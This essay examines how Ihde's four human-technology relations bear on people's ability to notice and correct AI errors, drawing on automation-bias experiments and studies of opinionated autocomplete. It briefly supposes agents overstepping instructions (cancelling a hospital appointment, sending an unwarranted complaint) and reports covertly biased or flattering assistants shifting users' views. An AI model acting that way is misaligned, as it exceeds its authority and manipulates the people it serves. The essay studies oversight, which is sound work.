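# How the way people relate to an AI system affects their ability to oversee it

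## Four ways of relating to a technology, and what oversight requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person watch what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Its success depends partly on the system and partly on what the person is paying attention to. Someone writing an email with an AI writing tool is thinking about the email, and someone reading an AI-written summary of a meeting is thinking about the meeting. Someone asking a chatbot for advice is dealing with the chatbot itself, while someone who has left an AI agent to sort invoices overnight is asleep. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little direction between them. All four people may be using the same underlying model and may need to catch the same kind of misbehaviour, meaning any output or action that they did not ask for and would not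 accept if they understood it. The cause may be error, bias, flattery, a false report or exceeded authority.

Long before chatbots, the American philosopher Don Ihde (1934–2024) described such differences by distinguishing embodiment, hermeneutic, alterity and background relations between people and technologies. He had telescopes, thermometers and heating systems in mind, and he was not developing a theory of supervision. Whether his categories help explain oversight is an open question, since a classification can be accurate and still predict nothing. Testing them requires an account of what oversight consists of and some evidence about how people fail at it.

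### From Heidegger's hammer to Ihde's four relations

In *Being and Time* (1927), the German philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that people at work attend to what they are making, and that a tool being used well "withdraws" from their attention. A carpenter who is hammering well focuses on the joint and hardly notices the hammer. Brey (2000), in *Technology and Embodiment in Ihde and Merleau-Ponty*, considers this passage the first observation of what Ihde would later call embodiment.

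The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty connected this idea to the body. In *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945), he described a blind man who, having learned to use a stick, perceives the things around him at its tip. He also described a typist who can find the keys without looking for them. A beginner hunts for each letter and keeps noticing the keyboard as an object, so a tool comes to withdraw from attention with practice. Ihde (2003), in *Postphenomenology*, credits Merleau-Ponty with the move from a mind that observes the world to a body that acts in it. Ihde had set out the four relations in *Technics and Praxis* (1979) and returned to them in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990).

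| Relation | Notation | Everyday example | What the person attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I–technology)→world | Looking at a street through glasses | The street |
| Hermeneutic | I→(technology–world) | Reading the outdoor temperature off a thermometer | The temperature, by way of the scale |
| Alterity | I→technology(–world) | Answering a cash machine's questions | The machine |
| Background | I(–technology/world) | Working in a centrally heated room | Almost anything except the heating |

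Brackets enclose things the person experiences together, and the arrow points at what the person perceives or interprets. Glasses are therefore on the person's side of the arrow and the thermometer is on the world's side. The formulas vary slightly between writers, and these follow *Machine Learning Uncertainty as a Design Material* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2021). Ihde gave no formula for the background relation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology*, so the last line of the table is a later writer's addition.

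The first two rows differ in how easily a person can catch errors. Someone wearing smudged glasses can take them off and compare. If a thermometer is stuck at 15 degrees, reading it more carefully won't reveal the fault, and the reader has to go outside to compare the reading with the weather. Ihde calls this second relation hermeneutic, from the Greek word for interpreting. In the alterity relation, the person deals with the technology itself. Ihde calls such a technology a quasi-other because the person treats it somewhat like another person, though it is not one. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives Sony's robot dog as an example and notes that the rest of the world recedes while someone plays with it.

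Each of these relations describes a way of using a device, so one device can fall under several. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?*, a course article from the University of Twente, puts the telephone under embodiment, since people talk through it to someone else, but puts the sound of a phone's notifications during a conversation under background. Ihde calls this multistability, meaning that a technology has no fixed identity apart from its uses. The typewriter and the telephone both began as equipment for people who were blind or hard of hearing, and other users soon made them into something else. Whether a relation to a product is hermeneutic or alterity therefore depends on what a given person is doing with it at a given moment, and the question can't be answered for the product alone.

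Two of the scheme's weak points bear on AI. First, Brey objects that Ihde defines embodiment as perceiving through a technology, although several of Ihde's own examples, such as the hammer, are mainly ways of acting. Brey's remedy is to count both. This seems right, and the use of AI for writing requires it, because a writer acts through the tool more than they perceive through it. Second, Ritter (2024) points out in *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* that the arrow in these diagrams never runs from the technology to the human. The notation therefore cannot show that an agent sending messages while its user is elsewhere is also acting on the user and on other people. Philosophers also disagree about how well the relations fit chatbots, a dispute that Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025) take up in *Materiality and Machinic Embodiment*.

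### Transparency, breakdown and what a tool leaves out

When a tool withdraws in the way Heidegger described, it becomes transparent in use, meaning that the person stops noticing it. In debates about AI, "transparency" usually means instead that outsiders can inspect how a system works. Transparency in use can discourage this inspection. A writing tool whose suggestions feel like the user's own next words is highly transparent in use, so the user has little occasion to inspect it.

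Instruments that people read can also become transparent. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives the example of a practised map reader, who looks at the sheet and sees the landscape. A person can therefore read a technology's output closely without ever examining the technology itself.

A withdrawn tool comes back into view through breakdown, a failure that makes the user notice and examine it. When a hammer's head comes loose, the carpenter notices the hammer as an object made of wood and steel. Romele (2024), in *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology*, describes the broken hammer as an invitation to step back and become aware of a relationship that was there all along. Oversight of AI systems can't rely on breakdown to reveal every fault, because a wrong figure in a fluent summary doesn't interrupt the user's work as a loose hammer head does. An error that triggers no warning and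 passes the available checks is a silent defect, and it produces no breakdown until its consequences arrive. Whether a breakdown restores careful scrutiny or only prompts a quick repair is an empirical question, and studies of people who review agents' work have some bearing on it.

Ihde also held that a technology always amplifies some of what people perceive while reducing the rest. A telescope enlarges the moon but removes the surrounding sky from view. An online chat puts people in touch with someone far away but shows them only that person's text. In *Technics and Praxis*, Ihde (1979) called every use of technology non-neutral because it transforms experience, for better or worse, and said he did not mean this as a complaint.

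The reduction is the greater concern for an overseer. A one-paragraph report of an agent's afternoon of work amplifies the outcome and leaves out most of the steps. The reader cannot tell from the report how much was left out or whether it mattered.

### Four steps, any of which can fail

Oversight is easier to analyse as a sequence of four steps. The person has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what happened, judge whether it is acceptable, and intervene while doing so can still help.

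In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to clear next week's internal meetings from a calendar, and the agent also cancels a hospital appointment. The user notices that Thursday is oddly empty. To understand why, they must work out that the agent cancelled the appointment and that the hospital now has the slot back. Judging that the cancellation was wrong is easy here, but it would be harder if the agent had left a plausible note about a scheduling clash. To intervene, the user must rebook before another patient takes the slot.

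Now attach numbers, also invented. Suppose that users notice half of such errors, understand 60% of those they notice, judge correctly 80% of those they understand, and act in time on 90% of those they judge correctly. The share of errors they stop is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216

or a little over one in five. No single rate looks disastrous. The multiplication needs no assumption that the steps are independent of one another, because each rate counts only the cases that survived the step before.

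At these rates, effort spent on helping users notice errors can raise the total more than perfecting the stop button. Perfecting the stop button raises the last rate from 0.9 to 1 and the total from 0.216 to 0.24. The same ten-point gain in noticing, from 0.5 to 0.6, raises the total to about 0.26. A user who notices half of the errors can never stop more than half, however well they do everything else.

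Oversight in practice is less orderly than this sequence. People sometimes halt a system on a bare suspicion and work out afterwards what it was doing, which skips two steps but may be wise when the possible damage is large. They also notice something, misunderstand it, and later look again. The sequence is still useful, within limits, for keeping people from treating "there was a human in the loop" as a single fact. A study of whether people spot errors, for example, measures only the first rate.

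### Automation bias

Psychologists had evidence on several of these steps well before modern AI, mostly from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking independently. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information.

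In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on automation bias, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the set-up most fully. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid displayed nothing for six events, and for six others it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted.

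Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, about 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also obeyed 3.92 of the six false instructions, about 65%, and only one of them obeyed none. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the published paper. (One passage of the NASA report puts the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%, but its own averages imply 59%.)

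The aided group did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided group got 83.03 right and the unaided group 71.85. The aided group therefore got about eleven more right on those events and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid is worth using if all errors matter equally, but not if it tends to fail where mistakes are most serious.

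The aid caught 94% of events, but the students who used it guessed on average that it caught about 81%. They still relied on it instead of checking for themselves, so simple overconfidence doesn't explain the result either. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds. Asking users how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to find out whether they are checking it.

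The evidence from pilots is reported only briefly, but it is important because students in a laboratory have little at stake. *Aviation Today* describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew-alert display falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, although they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found the related problem of complacency in both experts and novices. It arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not remove it.

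Skitka's group tested possible remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs and received different training and displays. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not reliably help. However, students who had learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. They still missed unannounced events as often as everyone else.

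An omission error is clearly a failure to notice. A commission error could be a failure to notice, if the student never looked at the gauge, or a failure of judgement, if the student looked and sided with the computer. Skitka's report leaves this question open. The students had accurate gauges on the same screen, whereas many users of an AI agent have only the agent's own account of what it did.

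### Anthropomorphism and social responses to computers

Some of the explanations that *Aviation Today* reports for automation bias are social. People slack off when they share a task with others, and they defer to authority. Both habits come from living among other people, which raises the question of why a computer would trigger them.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo gave the standard psychological account in *On Seeing Human* (2007). They proposed that people are more likely to anthropomorphize something when it resembles a person closely enough to bring knowledge about people readily to mind, when they want to explain and predict what it will do, or when they lack human company. A system that converses in fluent sentences meets the first condition almost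 automatically, and one that behaves unpredictably gives people a reason to want to explain and predict its behavior.

In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass reported that people respond socially to computers even when they hold no odd beliefs about them. In one experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different computer or paper, much as people are more polite about a colleague to that colleague's face. The computers were ordinary desktops displaying plain text, and the participants denied that they would ever be polite to one.

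A notice reading "this is an AI" might stop people from responding socially to a machine if those responses depended on a false belief, but Reeves and Nass's participants had no false belief to correct. Their result concerns politeness in a short laboratory task. It does not show that people accept bad advice from a machine they like, but it makes that a reasonable thing to look for.

### Which step each relation should weaken

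The research on automation bias and anthropomorphism did not use Ihde's categories. Combining that research with his categories gives four hypotheses, each of which could turn out to be false.

An embodiment relation should impair a person's ability to notice errors more than any other part of oversight. The person looks through the tool at the task, so they can notice an error only after it disrupts the task.

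A hermeneutic relation should interfere less with noticing, because the person is at least reading what the system produced. Understanding is likely to be weaker, because the reader learns about events through a representation that leaves part of them out. As with the stuck thermometer, reading more closely does not supply the missing information.

In an alterity relation, a person may oversee the technology poorly even while attending to it. The work on social responses suggests that a user who notices and fully understands a piece of advice may still judge it too kindly, because it came from a quasi-other that has been agreeable so far. If oversight required only attention to the technology, alterity should be the safest of the four relations.

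The background relation should make it harder to notice errors, as embodiment does, and also harder to intervene. A writer who notices a bad suggestion can delete it immediately, but a person who left a system running usually learns of an error from its effects, after an email has gone out or a file has disappeared.

A fair test of these hypotheses has to record what people were doing with a system, because the same user can relate to one product in all four ways in a single morning. It also has to measure each step of oversight separately. For instance, an experiment in which chatbot users let errors pass supports the claim about alterity only if it shows that they noticed the errors and excused them.

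## ChatGPT: one product in all four relations

Philosophers began sorting uses of ChatGPT into Ihde's four relations within a year of its release in November 2022. This is useful for thinking about oversight because the product stays the same while the use changes. Most of this literature is conceptual. It analyses examples, many of them imagined, and does not measure how many errors people catch.

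### An example for each relation

Mikael Laaksoharju and three co-authors made an early attempt in a 2023 book chapter. Two of them summarised it for general readers in *How to live well with AI chatbots* (Lennerfors and Laaksoharju, 2023). Their embodiment example is a chatbot that works as an extension of its user by drafting routine messages and scheduling meetings. Their hermeneutic example is a chatbot that picks out what matters in an email and what the sender wants. They also imagine a "truth-o-meter" that would rate politicians' claims during a televised debate.

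For the alterity relation, they describe a speaking partner with infinite patience. ChatGPT uses the word "I" even when it denies being a person, and its text appears on the screen as if someone were typing it. In the background relation, chatbots affect even people who are not using one, because readers start to suspect that any given text came from a machine.

Two of these examples fit less well than the others. A person who writes through a tool still attends to the words, but a person who has handed over their calendar may be attending to something else. Lennerfors and Laaksoharju ask whether a chatbot with enough information about its user's life should start to act independently. Once it does, the user is no longer acting through it, and the relation looks more like background. Their background example, suspicion of machine-written text, may well be a real social effect, but it involves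 no process that a user could watch or stop.

Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann quote a better background example from the chapter, in which software translates a video call and supplies supporting facts so seamlessly that the speakers stop noticing it. A mistranslation would change what people say to each other, and someone who noticed could switch the software off.

Laaksoharju's group also asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot which relation they had with their users. Both answers leaned towards the hermeneutic relation. However, a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence about what its users attend to, and Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann emphasize a different relation.

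### What the chat window changed

People used ChatGPT on the phones and laptops they already had, so whatever changed in their relation to the machine must have come from what was on the screen. Applications built on the earlier models GPT-2 and GPT-3 required the user to type the beginning of a text, which the model then continued. ChatGPT hid this process behind a window resembling a messaging app, where the user asks something and a reply appears. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann argue that this design draws people towards an alterity relation. In Ihde's terms, the design offers a path of least resistance, which people often follow but are not forced to.

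Users follow this path easily because they have had decades of practice at talking to people they can't see, first by telephone and later by email and text message. According to Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, they bring to ChatGPT the same habits of greeting, asking politely and saying thanks, and hardly find it strange. Siri and Alexa also talked, but they needed specific commands and often failed in frustrating ways, which spoiled the impression of a conversation partner. Like the people who used desktop computers in Reeves and Nass's studies, ChatGPT users respond socially to a machine even though they know it isn't a person.

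This has a consequence for oversight that Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann do not develop. People texting a well-informed friend usually assume that the friend would mention being unsure. Users may carry this assumption over to a language model, where it is not safe, and they will find it hard to suspend if they don't notice they are making it. This is only a plausible guess, since the article reports no data on users.

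Writers' accounts give some idea of how strong the pull is. *The Writer In-between* (Yaghoobian, 2025) draws on a 2022 study by Ippolito and colleagues in which poets and fiction writers used Wordcraft, a writing assistant built on a language model. Eugenia Triantafyllou felt she had to name the system. She rejected "Bot" as too generic and somewhat disrespectful, and chose "Rain Man", after the film. Ken Liu called attributing intentions to an AI "magical thinking", but also described it as mental scaffolding that a writer needs when composing a story with one. Aaron Winslow saw the tool simply as a way to write faster. Diana Hamilton avoided the chatbot interface because she disliked the pretence of talking to a person.

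These people had the same software and similar work, so the software alone did not determine which relation they were in. Hamilton's case still supports Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann, because she stayed out of the chat window to avoid the conversation. These few writers show that both attitudes occur, but not how common either is. Liu's remark is the most troubling for oversight, since it suggests that a user can reject a belief and still find it useful to act on it.

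### What one user can see during a session

A hypothetical tenant with a broken boiler uses ChatGPT to help write a letter to her letting agent. She pastes in a half-written sentence, has the system finish it, and carries on writing, with her attention on the letter. She can read the whole completed sentence and delete any of it, but she cannot see what other endings the model might have produced or why it produced this one. If the ending is firmer than she intended, she will notice only if she still remembers what she intended.

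She then pastes in her 30-page lease and asks what it says about repairs. ChatGPT answers in four tidy sentences. Reading them seems similar to reading a thermometer, but *ChatGPT, Postphenomenology, and the Human-Technology-Reality Relations* (Hongladarom and van der Vaeren, 2024) points out that a thermometer supplies data for a person to interpret, whereas ChatGPT adds its own layer of interpretation before the person sees anything. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is itself a kind of interpreter, though it labels this claim speculative. The claim relies on a modest idea of meaning, in which the output only has to make enough sense for everyday purposes.

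Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, rejects that step and reserves understanding for people who can be held accountable for how they read a text. On this view, the four-sentence summary is only a candidate reading of the lease. The tenant doesn't have to resolve the dispute about the word "interpreter", because both accounts imply that the summary may be wrong in more ways than a thermometer reading. It may omit an exception, give a minor clause too much weight, or settle an ambiguity that a lawyer would have argued about.

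According to Razeghi, readers of such output often don't know the sources and limits of the interpretation or what other interpretations are defensible, and they often can't trace it back to the supporting passages. The tenant is better placed than most because she has the lease and can look up the clause. Razeghi warns that fluent text creates an illusion of understanding and people stop checking. This argument is also conceptual, though it fits the results of Skitka's experiments on automation bias.

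Next she asks whether she may stop paying rent until the boiler works, and ChatGPT replies sympathetically, advising her to withhold half. She can now see the entire exchange and question any part of it. But if she types "are you sure?", she gets more output from the same model, which may correct the first answer but doesn't show her how it was produced.

Finally, suppose the product lets her schedule a task. She asks it to check the agent's website each morning for a repair date and to send a complaint on Friday if none has appeared. On Wednesday she hears nothing, which could mean that the agent has posted no date or that the page failed to load. On Thursday an engineer turns up unannounced and mends the boiler, but on Friday the system still sends the complaint in her name.

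Her ability to check the system did not depend on how much of it she could see. The conversation gave her the most text to look at, but the summary was the easiest output to check because she had the original. She saw the least of the scheduled task, which had the most direct effect on another person.

### Smooth to use and hard to inspect

Designers generally aim for transparency in use. *Varieties of Transparency*, by Andrada, Clowes and Smart, contrasts this with reflective transparency, or openness to inspection. Inspection here includes learning about a system's algorithms and training data, the energy and labour behind it, and its effects on users' abilities, as when people who rely on satellite navigation become worse at finding their way. The two kinds of transparency compete for attention, because a person examining a tool is not absorbed in the task at that moment.

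Andrada and colleagues borrow another distinction from the philosopher Richard Heersmink, between how easily people can use a tool without thinking about it and how easily they can read its output. ChatGPT is unusually easy in both ways, because anyone who can send a text message can operate it and its output is ordinary prose. Merleau-Ponty's typist had to practise before typing without thinking about the keyboard, and long practice with a tool usually teaches people where it fails. A new ChatGPT user has much of the same ease on the first day, without having learned where ChatGPT fails.

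The philosopher Michael Wheeler, whom Andrada and colleagues quote, observes that a device can have either kind of transparency without the other. A device that its users fully understand may be broken and therefore obtrusive, while one that users stop noticing may have impenetrable workings. They also cite him on the risk that "smart" tools which people learn to look through will bias their thinking unnoticed. *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, by Wheeler, counts many phone applications as smart machines, alongside self-driving cars, so the worry extends to ordinary products.

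If Wheeler is right about the risk, some tools should become noticeable again while people are using them. One way to do this is to make the tool a partner in dialogue, so that the user sees its classification of a situation as one view and can compare it with their own. ChatGPT shows the limits of this approach, because a chat window keeps the technology noticeable but shows the user only more output. It replaces an embodiment relation with an alterity relation, in which the user may pay attention and still trust the system too much.

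Andrada and colleagues think good timing can ease the conflict. In their example, someone driving with Google Maps needs directions that don't intrude, and a stream of explanations would be dangerous. The same person planning a route at home may want to know why the software recommends one road and to change its settings. A product can therefore offer both kinds of transparency, though probably not a high degree of both at once. Facebook's Edgerank, the algorithm that selected which posts people saw, was smooth to use but gave them very little to inspect or adjust.

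Timing is harder to get right with a chatbot. A driver knows when the planning ends and the driving starts, but the tenant's session had no such boundary, so she would have had to decide for herself when to stop and check. There may also be less to see of how a chatbot works, because even the designers of a neural network can be unsure how it produced a particular output, as Andrada and colleagues acknowledge. A link from each sentence of the summary to the relevant clause of the lease would probably have helped her more than any explanation of how the model worked.

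Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, doubt that people need to see inside a system to judge it. They argue that the public may not understand published code, whereas ride-hailing drivers have worked out how to game surge pricing without seeing Uber's algorithm. The example is good, but those drivers could watch the same system respond day after day. The tenant has only one summary of one lease, so they can't learn the system's faults from repeated results.

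### Objections to the four-part scheme

In practice, the relations overlap more than they did in the tenant's session. Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, imagines someone sketching a garden on a tablet while a language model generates the software they are using. The person stops noticing the stylus (embodiment), a slider shows the garden in other seasons (hermeneutic), a note suggests a water filter (alterity), and a simulation runs by itself (background). Drawing a single pond can involve all four. The relation can also change over months. Kudina (2021), in *Alexa, who am I?*, argues that people form ideas about a technology before they use it and revise them whenever the old meaning no longer fits.

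Rapid switching between relations makes Ihde's categories harder to apply, because when all four relations hold at once, the categories give no clear prediction of which step of oversight will fail. The switching doesn't refute the categories, since they describe uses and not products.

Rost keeps the four relations and adds a fifth, "co-disclosure", for cases in which the computer's functions arise during use. This matters for oversight because people can learn roughly what an ordinary program does from its menus, but when functions appear on demand, they have no fixed list to help them notice that the system has done too much.

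Another objection is that Ihde designed the scheme for material devices. He held that mathematics, for instance, becomes a technology only when a computer or an instrument gives it material form. Some of his successors, including Galit Wellner, would drop this emphasis on matter. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann keep it and call the interface "quasi-material", because a screen layout steers people much as the shape of a tool does, even though it is only information. An experimenter could test their reply by putting the same model behind a chat window for one group and a text-continuation box for another, then comparing how each group treats its errors. The reply is less useful for explaining the tenant's Friday complaint, which went out when she had no interface open.

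The most serious objection is political. Critics such as Andrew Feenberg and David Kaplan complain that a method built around one person and one device overlooks economic power and history. Longo and Kudina answer that apparently private encounters with a chatbot are already collective. They cite the trend of people asking ChatGPT to describe them and posting the result. One blogger found that his portrait "sounded like me without being about me". A Reddit user joked that the flattering description ChatGPT had produced fitted basically everyone on the site.

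That joke is about a fault that a lone user would struggle to detect, because a generic portrait can seem personal until other people post theirs. Comparing outputs is a form of oversight, but a diagram with a single "I" leaves it out. Longo and Kudina show that users can judge ChatGPT together, but not that they can change it. As Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann note, the ways people settle into using the chatbot depend partly on OpenAI's updates to the underlying model. OpenAI can change that model between one of the tenant's sessions and the next, and none of Ihde's four formulas includes the company.

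## Biased autocomplete: AI text inside the user's own writing

When someone lets a writing tool finish their sentence, the new words look like everything else they have written. A slant is harder to notice than a wrong date, because a tool that keeps suggesting points for one side of a debate can leave its user with a lopsided essay in which every sentence is defensible. Two studies by overlapping teams have measured how many people notice such a slant and how it affects their opinions.

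### An essay about social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For one group, the software secretly instructed the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other, why it is bad. The model tended to continue the writer's argument even when it opposed the intended side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side.

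Participants with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Haste explains part of the effect on the essays. On a scale from −1 to 1, essays shifted by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But they still shifted by 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes, which is plenty of time to write five sentences.

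Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. This is consistent with people noticing a tool mainly when it gets in their way, since a bias that matches the writer's view doesn't interrupt them. But participants who disagreed with the assistant were also less likely to report being influenced. About 20% of them said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 34% of those who agreed with it.

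Participants reported their prior opinions only at the end of the study, so the assistant had slightly influenced their answers. The study also could not separate the effect of reading the arguments from the effect of receiving them mid-sentence.

### Five more topics

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) addressed both gaps and also tested warnings. It reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs.

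The 1,485 participants in the first experiment each wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favor standardized tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group wrote without autocomplete but first read a list of the model's arguments. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed a question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

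The 1,097 participants in the second experiment had given their opinions weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, while GPT-4 offered suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view", after which the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. This is a familiar legal argument, and a reader could not tell from it that the system was biased.

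In the first experiment, people who used the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. That average could come from half of them moving one step, or from one in eight switching from a firm "no" to a firm "yes". In the second experiment, people who used the autocomplete moved from their earlier answers towards its position, while the control group did not move.

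Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. But these answers are an imprecise measure of how many noticed the slant, because a writer can notice a slant and approve of it. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a similar assistant, replaying each session on screen as they talked. One had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions, and explained, "Ultimately, no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong!" In terms of the four steps of oversight, this writer noticed the slant and then judged it leniently. The share who noticed may therefore be higher than the survey suggests.

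### Writers who accepted nothing

About 30% of the autocomplete users in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. Williams-Ceci words this a little more carefully in the same article, saying that attitudes shifted "even including" these people and that exposure alone "may be enough". The two statements are not quite equivalent, because the average attitude can shift even if some people's attitudes do not.

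These people also chose to refuse the suggestions, which makes them hard to compare with the control group. In the 2023 study, participants who disagreed with the model accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the refusers probably started out further from the model's position than average, which would tend to hide a shift in their opinions rather than create the appearance of one.

The interviews suggest how rejected text could still influence a writer. Some writers turned a suggestion down and then argued against it, so they wrote about a subject the assistant had chosen. Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and found that seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the topic appeared in the essay. The odds were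 still 1.65 times as high for text the participants had typed themselves.

Some of that correlation must come from the writers' influence on the suggestions, because the model continues whatever they have already typed. Someone writing about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone, so the assistant also influenced what people wrote.

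This makes the ability to delete a writing tool's bad suggestions immediately less of an advantage than it appears, because the writer has already read them.

### The same arguments as a list

In the first experiment, the group who read the list provides the most important evidence on whether the form of use matters. They saw similar arguments for the same side as the autocomplete users and wrote an essay on the same question, but their opinions moved less. If only the content mattered, the two groups should have moved by about the same amount.

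In Ihde's terms, the list puts its reader in something close to a hermeneutic relation, because they read it as a separate object before they start writing. Autocomplete is closer to embodiment because its text appears inside what the user is writing. Of the experiments discussed so far, this one comes closest to changing the relation while holding the content fixed.

The two conditions still differ in several ways. People read the list before writing, while the suggestions appeared at the cursor as they wrote, responded to what they had just typed and offered to save them effort. Any of these differences could explain why the suggestions shifted opinions more. The result also concerns opinions, not detection, so it doesn't show whether people who read the list were better at spotting the slant or noticed it no more but were less persuaded.

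In the preprint's abstract, the team attributed part of the influence to people working biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the later published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they claimed only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect. The published wording is safer, because the comparison with the list shows that something beyond the content contributed to the effect but cannot show what it was.

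### Warnings

Some participants in the second experiment learned before writing that the assistant was biased, and others learned it immediately afterwards. Neither notice reduced the shift, as Naaman, the senior researcher, told Scientific American (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar ones had protected people against misinformation.

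A writer who has been warned that the tool is biased still has to recognise the bias in a particular phrase while trying to compose the next one. The Eighth Amendment suggestion looks the same to someone who has read a warning. Training similarly did not help students in Skitka's simulator experiments notice what the aid failed to announce.

Debriefing is difficult for a different reason, which is that people have to work out which of their thoughts came from the tool. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants had to say where each idea and sentence had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower than for unaided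 work. A reduction that large would take someone from being right 19 times out of 20 to being right about half the time. Participants also overestimated how well they had done. Forgetting would have mattered less in the autocomplete study, where the debriefing came within minutes, but autocomplete doesn't keep the machine's text in a separate window, which may make its source harder to remember.

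Naaman told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before turning to AI, which gives him something to compare the suggestions with. The experiments did not test whether this precaution works.

Warnings have worked better in conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. A short notice that such systems can follow instructions to persuade and may present information selectively reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a similar experiment with 1,500 British adults. Support for a policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure and by 13.1 points with a label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by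 only 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

Warnings might work when the AI is a conversation partner but fail when it is part of the user's own writing. People who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can argue against it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that informed participants did more counterarguing. Someone using autocomplete has nothing obvious to argue against. In Waldron (2023), *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Naaman remarks that co-writing doesn't feel like being persuaded.

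The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. The warnings had different wording, and the chatbots argued openly for a position. The autocomplete experiment that tested warnings could also easily have missed a partial benefit because of its size. One of Orchinik and Rand's two studies was slightly larger, with 1,216 participants, and the effect of its general warning still fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). The autocomplete result is good evidence that a warning does not solve the problem, but it does not rule out a modest improvement.

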